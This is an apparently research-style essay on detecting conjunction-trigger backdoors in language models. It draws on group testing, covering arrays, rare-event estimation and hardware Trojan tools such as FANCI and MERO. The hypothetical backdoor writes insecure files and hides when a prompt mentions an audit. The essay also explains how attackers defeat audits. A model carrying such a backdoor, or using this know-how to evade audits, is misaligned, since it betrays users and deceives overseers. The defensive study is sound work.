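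The tests that failed on ordinary traffic now work. Each trigger feature has an influence of 0.8^4, or 0.41, so flipping it in ten random prompts will almost certainly change the output at least once. About 33 per cent of the Fourier weight lies at degree 0 and 41 per cent at degree 1, for a total of 74 per cent.

That is enough for the low-degree algorithm to succeed with d = 1. If a prompt contains j of the five trigger features, the terms of degree 0 and 1 add up to 0.33 + 0.41(j − 4). The sum is 0.74 when all five are present, 0.33 when four are present, and lower still with fewer. Only 0.74 exceeds the algorithm's cut-off of 1/2, so the algorithm classifies every prompt correctly if its coefficients are accurate. The coefficients are also easy to find, because with 1,000 prompts a trigger feature's coefficient is about 22 times its sampling error. Blais's junta test works again too,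 because the trigger now differs from every function of four features on at least 8 per cent of inputs. With ε = 0.08, the test's comparisons take at most 1,500 queries.

### The audit step by step

1. List the candidate features, with a phrase or setting that puts each one into a prompt.
2. Choose several background prompts and a check on the output.
3. Build each prompt by deciding at random, feature by feature, whether to include it.
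4. Run the prompts and note which ones fire. Rerun those, and try them on a trusted reference model as well, to rule out ordinary mistakes.
5. Repeat with fresh combinations, other backgrounds and other values of p.

If the trigger is a conjunction, every prompt that fires it contains all of its features. At p = 0.8, an unrelated feature appears in 80 per cent of these prompts, so the chance that it appears in all of m firings is 0.8^m. With 1,000 candidate features, the chance that any unrelated one appears in all of 52 firings is less than 1 per cent. The auditor can expect 52 firings from about 160 prompts.

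If the trigger only needs certain features to be present, a single prompt containing every listed feature would set it off. But the auditor wouldn't learn which features mattered, and the prompt would fail if the trigger also needed a listed feature to be absent. Including each feature with a probability such as 0.8 is a compromise.

One trigger can also hide another, because many of the prompts that would reveal the second already set off the first. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2014) gets around this by leaving out one feature of the known trigger and including everything else on the list. For the Norvane trigger this takes three prompts, one without the year, one without the company and one without YAML. Any second conjunction of listed features fires on at least one of them, unless it contains every feature of the first, which makes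 it redundant. With s known triggers of k features each, the method takes up to k^s prompts.

### Group testing, covering arrays and universal sets

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) traces the idea of testing many things at once to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman about screening American recruits for syphilis. Testing every man's blood separately was expensive, so Dorfman proposed mixing samples and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. After a positive result, the tester can split the pool and search for the infected men. Ambainis and colleagues say binary search takes about log n tests to find one infected soldier among n, and about k log n to find all of them if there are k.

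In group testing, a pool of blood samples is positive if any one sample is positive, which is an OR. A conjunction trigger needs all its features, so the auditor starts from a prompt that fires and removes features from it. Removing a feature corresponds to adding a sample to the pool, and the backdoor stops firing if the removed set includes at least one trigger feature. Identifying a trigger of k = 5 features among n = 1,000 takes about k log₂ n ≈ 50 tests, but the auditor must first find a prompt that fires.

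For that first step, the auditor needs a set of prompts that contains every possible trigger. A covering array of strength k is a list of on/off settings in which, for any k features, every pattern of presence and absence occurs at least once. Learning theorists call this an (n, k)-universal set. With k = 5, each set of five features has 32 patterns.

Such lists are short compared with the number of patterns they cover. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos used covering arrays to test chips and reported the array sizes for 128 inputs. Eleven tests cover every pattern on every pair of inputs, 252 cover every pattern on every set of five, and 17,544 cover every pattern on every set of eight. The 252 tests can cover about 8.5 billion patterns because each test sets all 128 inputs, and so contains one pattern for each of the 265 million sets of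 five.

An auditor doesn't need a special construction, because random settings work nearly as well. Take 1,000 features and switch each one on or off with a fair coin. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five features, and so about 264 trillion patterns to cover. A random prompt misses a given pattern with probability 31/32, and m independent prompts all miss it with probability (31/32)^m. The chance that the list misses at least one pattern is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the auditor needs

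264 trillion × (31/32)^m ≤ 0.01.

A list of 1,191 random prompts includes every pattern on every set of five features with 99 per cent probability. The same calculation gives about 67,000 prompts for triggers of ten features and 120 million for triggers of twenty. Bshouty shows that a random list needs on the order of k·2^k·log n prompts and that any list needs at least on the order of 2^k·log n, so careful construction can shorten the list by a factor of at most about k.

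The 1,200 prompts give a stronger guarantee than many audits need. If the attacker fixed the trigger before the auditor drew the prompts, 95 random prompts have a 95 per cent chance of hitting any given five-feature pattern. The 1,200 prompts cover all the patterns at once, which matters if the attacker knows the test list. Voyiatzis and colleagues compared their array of 252 tests with 252 random ones and found that the random list covered 99.96 per cent of the patterns on five inputs but missed about 3.3 million. An attacker who had seen the list could have picked one of those. A developer who reuses a published list of test prompts runs the same risk unless the list covers every pattern.

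### Triggers that need features to be absent

An attacker can also require some features to be absent. For example, the Norvane backdoor could be set not to fire whenever the prompt mentions a test or an audit. Such conditions rarely block the trigger in ordinary use, because most features are absent from most prompts, but they make it fire less often in a design that includes every feature at a high rate. At p = 0.8, a trigger that needs five features present and another five absent fires on about one prompt in 9,500, compared with one in 1,024 at p = 1/2.

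If a random prompt includes each feature independently with probability p, it meets a condition that requires r features to be present and s to be absent with probability p^r(1 − p)^s. This is largest at p = r/(r + s). Abasi and colleagues use this value of p to build random lists that cover every choice of r present and s absent features. An auditor who doesn't know r and s can divide the prompts among several values of p.

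If a trigger can require each feature to be either present or absent, the number of prompts needed to rule out a backdoor doubles with each extra feature, however the auditor chooses them. This holds even if the auditor already knows which k features the trigger uses and lacks only the pattern of present and absent features. There are 2^k possible patterns, and each prompt matches exactly one. A prompt that doesn't activate the backdoor rules out only the pattern it matches, so the auditor must test all 2^k patterns to be certain that the model is clean.

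Choosing prompts adaptively or at random doesn't help much. Until the first firing every answer is the same, so there is nothing to adapt to. If the attacker picks the pattern uniformly at random, q prompts include it with probability at most q/2^k, and an even chance of success takes 2^(k−1) prompts. That is 16 prompts for k = 5, about 524,000 for k = 20, and about 550 billion for k = 40, which would take more than 1,700 years at ten prompts a second.

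Bshouty proves a stronger bound for the case where the auditor doesn't know the features either. If every answer is "clean" but the prompts are missing some pattern on some k features, the model could have a trigger with that pattern. The prompts in an all-clean run can therefore rule out every trigger only if they form a universal set, which takes order 2^k·log n prompts. Atici and Servedio (2007), in *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas*, state that learning a k-junta similarly takes at least order 2^k + log n examples, even if the learner can make queries.

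These bounds apply to influence estimates, Fourier methods and every other technique that uses only yes/no answers. They don't apply if the auditor can read the weights. They also don't apply if the auditor can see a graded output, such as the log-odds of an unsafe line of code, that changes when only part of the trigger is present.

### Limits on what a prompt can hold

The calculations so far assume that a prompt can contain hundreds of features. If a prompt can contain only 20 of 1,000 features, and the auditor includes each with probability 0.02, a five-feature trigger fires on about three in a billion prompts. With exactly 20 features in every prompt, the rate is about two in a billion. Even careful selection can't make this design practical, because each prompt contains only 15,504 sets of five features, so covering all 8.25 trillion sets takes at least 532 million prompts.

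The number of features a prompt can contain matters much less for short triggers. If each prompt contains a fixed number of the 1,000 features, chosen at random, the number of prompts needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one fires the trigger is as follows.

| Features in each prompt | Three-feature trigger | Five-feature trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 437,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 100 | 3,080 | 328,000 |
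| 500 | 23 | 96 |
| 800 | 5 | 8 |

Increasing the number of features in each prompt from 20 to 100 reduces the work needed to activate a five-feature trigger by a factor of nearly 5,000. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore first look for ways to fit more features into each prompt, for instance by spreading them over a long document or several turns of a conversation.

Some features are mutually exclusive. A request can't state that the year is both 2027 and 2031, and a request for both YAML and JSON is different from a request for either one. Such features are values of a slot that holds one value at a time, so their inclusion rates can't add up to more than 1. If a template has 30 slots with ten options each, a trigger that fixes three slots fires on one random prompt in 1,000. Covering every combination of values for every set of three slots with 99 per cent probability takes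 about 20,000 random prompts, and doing the same for every set of five takes about 2.8 million. Any design needs at least 100,000 prompts to cover five slots, because five slots have that many combinations of values and each prompt contains only one of them.

Sometimes the auditor can loosen the restriction. If the trigger is just that "Norvane" appears in the prompt, the companies aren't mutually exclusive, because one prompt can name 50 of them. But a list of 50 employers probably won't satisfy a trigger that requires the user to work for Norvane. The auditor has to decide which condition the feature represents, and test both if unsure.

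A prompt with 800 features at ten words each contains 8,000 words of unrelated details. Given such a prompt, a clean model may mistakenly write an unsafe file, which looks like a backdoor firing. The auditor can check for this by rerunning suspicious prompts with fewer features. A backdoored model may also fail to respond to a trigger buried in the middle of the prompt, and the auditor will then miss the backdoor. To estimate how often this happens, the auditor can plant their own conjunction trigger in a copy of the model and measure how often it fires in crowded prompts.

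An auditor can tolerate a partial loss of sensitivity. If only one triggered prompt in ten shows the planted behaviour, a five-feature trigger at p = 0.8 still produces it on 3.3 per cent of prompts, and 90 prompts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If crowding suppresses the backdoor altogether, more prompts of the same kind won't help, and the auditor has to return to shorter prompts and use the larger counts in the table.

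A trigger might depend on features that no prompt can contain, such as a date that the model reads from a tool, instructions that only the deploying company can set, or a later round of fine-tuning. The auditor can fake some of these by running the model in a simulated deployment. With white-box access, they could also set internal features directly. But there may be no prompt that produces the resulting combination of activations, so an unsafe output found this way doesn't prove that a user could cause it.

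### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Several research groups have tried to measure rare model behaviour without relying on it to appear in ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when plain sampling finds no instance of a behaviour, we can't tell whether its probability is one in 10 billion or vastly smaller. Their main alternative is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the behaviour more common. Each input x that produces the behaviour is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, so that the estimate is right on average.

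Raising the inclusion rate from 0.01 to 0.8 is the first step of importance sampling. The second step, reweighting the results to estimate the natural firing rate, fails if the auditor applies it to the whole feature list, because the weight is a product over all 1,000 features and varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude between prompts. Once the auditor knows the trigger, they can ignore the other features. In the five-feature example, every firing then has weight (0.01/0.8)^5, and multiplying this by the observed firing rate of 33 per cent gives the natural rate of one in 10 billion. The design therefore gives a usable estimate of how often ordinary users would set off the trigger only after the auditor has found it.

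Wu and Hilton tested automatic ways of choosing q on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had about 65,000 model calls to estimate how often a target token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. One method raises the probability of input tokens that increase the target's score on average, treating each position separately. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs with higher scores. Both beat plain sampling, and the random walk was the better of the two on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there.

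Conjunctions are hard for these searches. Treating positions separately captures only each token's average effect, which is close to zero for a rare conjunction. The random walk needs the score to rise as the input gets closer to the trigger, so it gets no guidance if an input with four of the five features scores no higher than an input with none. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the searches on the same benchmark and found that, for the rarest tokens, the searches often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. An auditor should treat such a zero like any other run in which the conjunction never fired.

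Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones. It keeps the highest-scoring samples, copies and perturbs them, raises the threshold and repeats, then multiplies the fractions that passed each threshold to estimate the rare event's probability. This would work well for a conjunction if the score counted how many trigger features were present. With five features, each occurring naturally with p = 0.01, the hardest step would be from four features to five, with a probability of about one in 500. The auditor would need thousands of samples instead of tens of billions. But this depends on a score that responds to partial triggers, and an attacker has a strong incentive to train the model to prevent that.

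Parulekar and Liu's method also works on the model's activations instead of its text. This avoids the failed searches but requires a statistical model of which activations are plausible. Where that model was poor, some estimates were far too low. An older method by Wu and Hilton, which recombines parts of observed activations, tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing between the two methods according to which error would be worse. For a safety audit, that usually means choosing the one that overestimates.

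#### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Other work keeps the prompt fixed and studies how the model's replies vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 random replies per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. A backdoor could likewise write the unsafe file in only a small fraction of replies to triggered prompts, and testing one reply per prompt would then usually miss it.

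Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities by sampling from an altered version of the model, whose activations they push towards harmful answers, and then reweighting the results. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The method needs examples of harmful output to build the altered model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid needing these examples by training the altered model on a smooth stand-in for the target event. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) needs no training. It samples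 from the original model but shifts sampling during generation towards partial replies that seem likely to lead to the target event.

These methods are useful to an auditor mainly because they give a probability instead of a yes/no answer. Suppose the Norvane model writes the unsafe file with probability one in a billion on ordinary prompts, but one in a million when two of the three features are present. Plain sampling would make the model look clean in both cases, but a good estimator would reveal the difference, and the auditor could then add features one at a time. Whether real backdoors show such a difference is an open question. The experiments of Angell, Yang and their colleagues used models without planted triggers, and a carefully trained backdoor might show no difference.

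In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt in a small test set produces the bad behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extrapolate to much larger numbers of prompts. Using 900 test prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten for 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the extreme values follow a smooth trend. A conjunction trigger breaks that trend because the probability can jump from almost zero to almost one on a single prompt in 10 million, and the ten highest values from prompts without the trigger can't be used to predict the jump.

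### Reporting an audit that found nothing

An audit without a firing still gives an upper bound on the firing rate. If the backdoor fires on a fraction r of the auditor's prompts, N independent prompts all come back clean with probability (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives a 95 per cent upper bound of

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

For 1,200 clean prompts, the bound is 0.25 per cent. It applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts, so what it rules out depends heavily on that distribution. If the prompts are ordinary traffic, the bound doesn't rule out even a two-feature trigger whose features are each present with probability p = 0.01, because that trigger fires on only one prompt in 10,000. If the prompts are drawn so that p = 0.5 for each listed feature, the bound rules out any given trigger that requires up to eight listed features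 to be present or absent. If p = 0.8, it rules out any given trigger that requires up to 26 listed features to be present and none to be absent.

The calculation assumes that the model visibly misbehaves on every prompt that contains the trigger. If the auditor's planted trigger fired in only half of the prompts that contained it, the limit for half-on prompts falls from eight features to seven. The formula also requires independent random prompts, so it doesn't apply to a constructed covering array. For an array, the auditor can instead state that the prompts included every pattern up to strength k.

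To interpret the bound, a reader needs to know which features were on the list, how the prompts expressed them, the largest k covered, whether the design allowed for absent features, and which combinations were impossible. The backgrounds matter just as much, because a result from one may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

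A useful report on the Norvane model might state that the auditor tested 1,000 named features in six kinds of coding request, with 200 half-on prompts for each kind and one reply per prompt, and saw no file with certificate checks turned off. For each kind of request, 200 prompts have a 99.8 per cent chance of including any given pattern of five features. If every request was for YAML, the report should add that, because the audit would not have tested for a backdoor that fires only on JSON.

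## Results of the same methods on hardware backdoors

Chip engineers searched for conjunction triggers years before anyone trained a backdoored language model. Chip companies usually buy parts of their designs from other firms and send the designs to an outside factory, and someone at either place could add a few malicious gates. Engineers call these gates a hardware Trojan. Its trigger is a small circuit that switches on when several internal signals take rare values together, and its payload then corrupts a result or leaks a key. The signals are already bits, so the Boolean methods apply without encoding.

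The two best-known tools assume different kinds of access. FANCI, which Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan published in 2013, analyses a design from an untrusted supplier before anyone builds the chip. MERO, from 2009, starts from a trusted design and produces test inputs for chips that an untrusted factory has made from it.

### FANCI: influence inside a netlist

A netlist is the complete list of a circuit's gates and the wires between them. An engineer can trace any wire back to the wires that feed it, so each wire is a Boolean function of a known set of inputs. For each input, FANCI computes a control value, the share of truth-table rows in which flipping that input changes the wire. This is the input's influence under uniform inputs. Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, gives the procedure:

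1. Pick a wire and list the inputs that feed it.
2. Sample rows of its truth table uniformly at random, usually 32,768 of them, because the full table for 64 inputs has 2^64 rows.
3. In each sampled row, set one input to 0 and then to 1, and count how often the wire changes. Repeat for every input.
4. Combine the control values into a single score, such as their mean or median.
5. Flag the wire if the score is below a threshold, and read that part of the design by hand.

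Another score, triviality, is the share of rows in which the wire itself is 0. A wire with triviality very close to 0 or 1 rarely changes.

Waksman's example is a multiplexer, a circuit that passes one of four data inputs to its output, and two selection bits choose which one. Each data input affects the output only when selected, so its control value is 0.25. Each selection bit affects the output when the two data inputs it chooses between differ, so its control value is 0.5. If an attacker adds 64 inputs that change the output only when they match a secret key, flipping one of them affects the output only when the other 63 already match, so each has a control value of about 2^(−63).

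With 32,768 samples, FANCI will almost certainly measure these values as zero. A measured zero is useless to an auditor who can only query a model, because every irrelevant feature also measures as zero. In a netlist, however, a truly irrelevant input would normally not be connected. An input that is wired to the output but never seems to affect it is therefore suspicious, and FANCI can flag the wire without finding the key.

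Waksman also proved that, in a circuit without memory, every input of a rare trigger has a low control value. Suppose the trigger wire is 1 in a fraction ε of the rows of its truth table. Flipping one input pairs up the rows, and the wire changes within a pair only if exactly one of the two rows fires the trigger. There are half as many pairs as rows, so the input's control value is at most 2ε. Random testing can catch the more common triggers. About 3,000 uniform random tests have a 95 per cent chance of firing any given trigger with ε above one in 1,000, and each input of a rarer trigger has a control value below one in 500.

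Because FANCI picks rows at random, it also avoids a weakness of Unused Circuit Identification, a 2010 tool that flagged circuitry left unused throughout a design's test suite. The supplier often writes those tests, and a malicious supplier could write them to keep the backdoor from being flagged.

### FANCI on benchmark circuits

Waksman ran FANCI on 18 backdoored circuits from TrustHub, a public benchmark collection. Every scoring method flagged at least one wire in every backdoor, which was enough for the engineers to work out what each backdoor did. The mean and median tended to flag the payload, and triviality tended to flag the trigger.

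FANCI's false-positive rate was about 8 per cent for eleven backdoored versions of a small serial-port controller, and below 1 per cent for the other seven circuits. The number of false positives stayed roughly constant as designs grew, so the rate fell. The controllers' triggers were also the easiest to fire by accident, with probabilities as high as one in a million, compared with about one in 2^150 for the rarest trigger in the other circuits. Waksman concludes that FANCI does better on large designs and well-hidden backdoors. The benchmarks can't separate the effect of size from that of concealment, since the smallest circuits also had the least hidden triggers.

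Most false positives came from legitimate circuits that respond to rare events, such as the top bit of a large counter or the logic that handles division by zero. An engineer can usually recognise these. On a processor core with no backdoor, FANCI produced no false positives with the mean or triviality scores in the 54 modules it analysed. Two larger modules were not analysed because analysing them would have taken an estimated 3,000 to 10,000 hours on one laptop core.

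### The red team contest

Nobody designed the backdoors in academic benchmarks to defeat FANCI, so its developers sought a harder test by inviting attacks at New York University's 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. Research groups from several continents acted as red teams, each hiding one digital backdoor per design. They could use their own designs, and some submissions lacked source code or a specification. An undetected backdoor earned between one point, if it was frequently active, and five, if even thorough testing would miss it. The blue team, which included FANCI's developers, had roughly three days for all the submissions and spent about an hour per design on manual analysis.

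FANCI caught all the stealthy backdoors but only a few of the frequently active ones. The three teams that the judges ranked highest built seven backdoors, two of which the blue team examined after the contest. FANCI detected four:

- One needed a 66-bit code. A comparison of the module's external inputs and outputs might have missed it, but FANCI analyses every wire in between, and an AND gate with 66 inputs is easy to notice.
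- The other three attacked encryption and random-number circuits. Two of them took considerable manual work to confirm.

FANCI missed two backdoors that were active during ordinary clock or reset events. It also performed poorly on the seventh backdoor, which fired fairly often and was in a very convoluted design. An engineer reading that design would have seen at once that something was wrong but had trouble working out what the backdoor did.

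The misses are consistent with Waksman's proof, which covers only triggers that rarely fire. Waksman and colleagues recommend using FANCI with ordinary testing, which should catch backdoors that fire often. Their result is encouraging, but they were evaluating their own tool and had time to analyze some large designs only partially. Attackers have since produced designs that escape this kind of analysis, and *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* (Cruz and Hamlet, 2025) cites such work.

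### MERO: making rare signals coincide

FANCI can't detect a backdoor added at the factory, because the netlist doesn't contain it. The chip's owner then has to trigger the backdoor by testing, without knowing which signals it uses. Even a circuit of 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals, too many to target one by one. A covering array of the chip's external inputs isn't enough, because each internal signal can depend on many of those inputs.

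In 2009, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, proposed driving each rare signal to its rare value many times and letting the combinations occur by chance. Their method works as follows:

1. Simulate the trusted design on 100,000 random inputs, and list the signals that take one of their two values at most 20 per cent of the time.
2. Sort the random inputs by the number of rare values each one produces.
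3. Starting with the best input, flip its bits one at a time, and keep a flip if it produces more rare values.
4. Add the improved input to the test set if it helps a signal that has not yet taken its rare value 1,000 times.
5. Stop when every listed signal has reached 1,000.

To see why this should work, suppose that the signals are independent and that the rarest signal in a trigger takes its rare value N times. The trigger fires on each of those occasions if the other k − 1 signals also take their rare values, so the expected number of firings is

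N · p₂p₃…p_k,

where p₂ to p_k are the probabilities of the other signals' rare values. With N = 1,000 and every probability equal to 0.2, a two-signal trigger fires about 200 times, a four-signal trigger 8 times, and an eight-signal trigger 0.01 times. Each added signal reduces the expected number of firings by a factor of five, and making up for eight signals would need a far larger N.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured coverage on eight standard circuits by sampling up to 100,000 possible triggers for each and counting how many the tests fired. MERO fired 99.4 per cent of two-signal triggers and 93.5 per cent of four-signal triggers. The 100,000 random inputs fired 98.8 and 88.7 per cent, so MERO's main advantage was using about 85 per cent fewer tests. Standard tests for manufacturing defects fired 74.6 per cent of two-signal triggers and only 19.7 per cent of four-signal ones.

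Firing the trigger doesn't always reveal the backdoor, because the error also has to reach an output the tester can see. MERO exposed 82.8 per cent of the backdoors that had four-signal triggers. An auditor of a language model has the same problem when a prompt fires the trigger but the output check doesn't cover the resulting behaviour.

### Longer triggers and larger chips

Lyu and Mishra's *Automated Trigger Activation by Repeated Maximal Clique Sampling* (2020) tested MERO on eight-signal triggers, with the rarity threshold lowered to 10 per cent for the standard circuits and 0.5 per cent for a memory controller and a processor. MERO's average coverage fell to 30.7 per cent.

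| Trigger | Random tests | MERO | Lyu and Mishra's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 signals (2009 experiment) | 98.8% | 99.4% | not tested |
| 4 signals (2009 experiment) | 88.7% | 93.5% | not tested |
| 8 rarer signals (2020 experiment) | 13.4% | 30.7% | 93.1% |

Results varied widely between circuits around this average. MERO fired every sampled trigger in one circuit, none in the memory controller and 0.2 per cent in the processor. The formula for independent signals predicts almost no firings for eight-signal triggers, so the successes probably came from signals that tend to take their rare values together.

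Lyu and Mishra's method, TARMAC, builds each test to produce as many rare values as possible. It adds rare signals to a set in random order, using a solver to check whether one input can still produce all the rare values in the set. A solver is a program that finds an input meeting a list of logical conditions. If no such input exists, TARMAC leaves out the latest signal. When no more signals can be added, the solver produces one test that fires every trigger made from the rare values in the set. A test that produces 50 rare values fires about 537 million different eight-signal triggers, and a test that produces 100 fires about 186 billion. MERO's tests usually produced fewer than 50. With the same number of tests, TARMAC reached 98.6 per cent coverage on the memory controller and 95.6 per cent on the processor.

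In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra later compared methods on triggers of one to six signals. They measured average coverage of 29.8 per cent for MERO, 72.8 per cent for TARMAC and 93.7 per cent for TGRL, which improves MERO's search with reinforcement learning. Their own two methods use the industrial software that normally generates tests for manufacturing defects. One drives each rare signal to its rare value many times, as MERO does, and reached 94.2 per cent. The other produces many rare values at once, as TARMAC does, and reached 100 per cent.

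These percentages depend heavily on who ran the experiment. On the c2670 circuit, Chakraborty and colleagues found that MERO exposed 90 per cent of backdoors with four-signal triggers. Jayasena and Mishra used the same rarity threshold and the same target of 1,000 activations, but found that it exposed only 28 per cent. The mix of trigger sizes differed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The newest method also performs best in each of these papers, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

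The older methods also scale poorly. In Jayasena and Mishra's experiments, MERO failed on designs with more than about 100,000 signals, and TARMAC couldn't process even the smallest version they tested of an encryption core. Their own MERO-like method ran on processor cores with up to 498,000 signals.

#### Testing a chip without its design

All these test generators need a trusted netlist, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write programs that cause rare internal events in an open-source processor, then ran them on two other processors. They counted an event as rare if its signal was active or changed value at most 5 per cent of the time. The programs caused 83 per cent of the rare events in a processor with the same instruction set and 85 per cent in one with a similar set.

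Results for combinations of events ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic. The joint probabilities ranged from 0.24 to about 5 in 10^16, so these averages are weak evidence about the rarest triggers. Hasan and colleagues also worked with simulated processors, where they could see which events occurred, whereas the buyer of a real chip would see only its outputs.

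Other researchers train classifiers to recognise infected netlists. The best one in *Netlist‑Level Design and Evaluation of Stealthy Hardware Trojans* (2025) was 99.26 per cent accurate on benchmark circuits. Even if that accuracy held in practice for both clean and infected designs, a company with one infected design in 1,000 would get about seven false alarms for each real backdoor.

### Why neural networks are harder

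FANCI works because a netlist divides a chip into small functions with few inputs. Most wires in a clean design depend on a handful of others, so a 66-input AND gate stands out. Large numbers of inputs are normal in a typical neural network, where each unit adds up weighted values from all the units in the previous layer, often thousands of them, and almost none of the weights is exactly zero. Training also leaves huge numbers of connections with no measurable effect, which would be suspicious in a circuit, where each wire takes up space and a designer put it there for a reason.

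Low influence is also normal in a network with no backdoor. If a unit outputs 1 when more than half of its 10,001 yes/no inputs are 1, flipping one input changes the output only when the other 10,000 are evenly split, so each input has an influence of about 0.008. Giving the inputs unequal weights cannot raise the average. Real units also output numbers instead of bits, so an auditor has to decide how large a change in output counts, and the control values depend on that choice.

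The triggers also differ in size. A hardware trigger can combine 64 bits that are each 1 half the time, so each bit has a tiny control value. The Norvane trigger has only three features, each with an influence of 1/4 on uniform inputs. A typical harmless detail has far less influence, so a search for unusually low values would miss the trigger's features. On ordinary prompts their influences are tiny, but so are those of most features in a clean model.

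MERO and its successors transfer better to language models. An auditor can write many rare features into one prompt directly, without a solver, and the gain from packing more features into each test is the same as for TARMAC. But the auditor's list of prompt features may omit one that the trigger uses, whereas a netlist includes every signal a trigger could use. An auditor who targets the model's internal features instead needs prompts that activate several of them together. A solver can often find such an input for a circuit or prove that none exists, but no solver can do this for a large language model.

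Chip testers also have a trusted design that gives the correct output for every test. Language models rarely have such a reference, so Haselhorst and colleagues had to train their own.

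## Recovering the whole trigger from one triggered prompt

Finding the first triggered prompt can take millions of queries. Once an auditor has one, from a designed search or a user's complaint, a few dozen more queries are usually enough to identify a conjunction. The prompt must contain every feature the trigger requires, so the auditor only has to search its words.

Removing any one required feature from the triggered prompt stops the behaviour, while removing an irrelevant word has no effect on it. So each required feature has full influence around this prompt, even if it has almost none on ordinary prompts.

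### Binary search over the prompt

The simplest method deletes one token at a time, which takes n queries for n tokens. Binary search takes about k log₂ n queries. Suppose the Norvane model receives a short request for a settings file, together with 512 tokens of surrounding detail that contain the whole trigger. The auditor leaves the request unchanged.

1. Keep the first 256 tokens and blank out the rest. If the backdoor still fires, the whole trigger is in the first half. If not, at least one required token is in the second half.
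2. Move the cut left after a firing and right after a failure, halving the range each time, to find the shortest opening stretch that fires. Its last token is required.
3. Keep that token, discard everything after it, and repeat the search on the tokens before it.
4. Stop when the tokens found so far fire without any of the others.

If "Norvane" is token 388 and comes last of the three, the first search tries cuts at 256, 384, 448, 416, 400, 392, 388, 386 and 387. The backdoor fires at 388 but not at 387, so token 388 is required. The other two searches also take at most nine queries each, so the three searches take at most 27 in total. Step 4 adds three checks, and removing each found token from the original prompt adds three more.

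No method that relies on yes/no answers could use many fewer queries than binary search. There are about 22 million sets of three tokens among 512, so telling them all apart takes at least 25 answers. Binary search keeps its advantage for long triggers, with about 180 queries for 20 features. But when deleting tokens one at a time, all 512 queries can run at once, whereas each step of a binary search depends on the last answer.

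### What breaks the search

One wrong answer sends a binary search into the wrong half. If the backdoor fires on only 90 per cent of triggered prompts, and about half of the 27 queries contain the trigger, the whole search has roughly a one in four chance of finishing without an error. If untriggered prompts never misfire, the auditor can run each query up to three times and count any firing as a yes. This cuts the chance of an error anywhere in the search to below 3 per cent and takes at most 81 queries. If untriggered prompts sometimes misfire, the auditor needs more repeats and a majority vote.

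Testing a list of random maskings is less sensitive to missed firings. As in the designed search for a first firing, the auditor looks for the tokens present in every prompt that fires. If each token is kept with probability 3/4, about 90 prompts are usually enough to isolate a three-feature trigger, or 100 if one triggered prompt in ten fails to fire. A missed firing only loses one data point, but a false firing is more harmful because it can rule out a genuine feature.

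Some prompts satisfy two triggers. If the two share no features, deleting any single word leaves one of them intact, so one-at-a-time deletion finds nothing. Binary search still returns one complete conjunction. The auditor should then remove one of that conjunction's tokens from the original prompt and, if the backdoor still fires, search again.

Trained backdoors also tend to respond to more than the exact trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained a model on the trigger "James Bond" and found that the two words contributed unequally, that "Bond James" was much less effective, and that the model also responded to variants with a similar word swapped in. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that in backdoored add-ons for image generators, most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar internal representations, could set off the behaviour.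 A deletion search on such a model may stop at a fragment. The auditor should treat the recovered words as one example of an input that sets off the behaviour, and try synonyms and other word orders before writing a rule.

Deletion can also change what the prompt asks for. If the auditor had blanked out the request for a settings file, the model would have written no file, and "settings" would have looked like part of the trigger. Replacing words, such as 2027 with 2026 or Norvane with another company, avoids some of this problem. It also keeps the prompt's length fixed, which matters for a trigger with a length condition. But the replacement may itself interact with the backdoor, so *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tries several substitutes that barely affect clean prompts and takes the median result.

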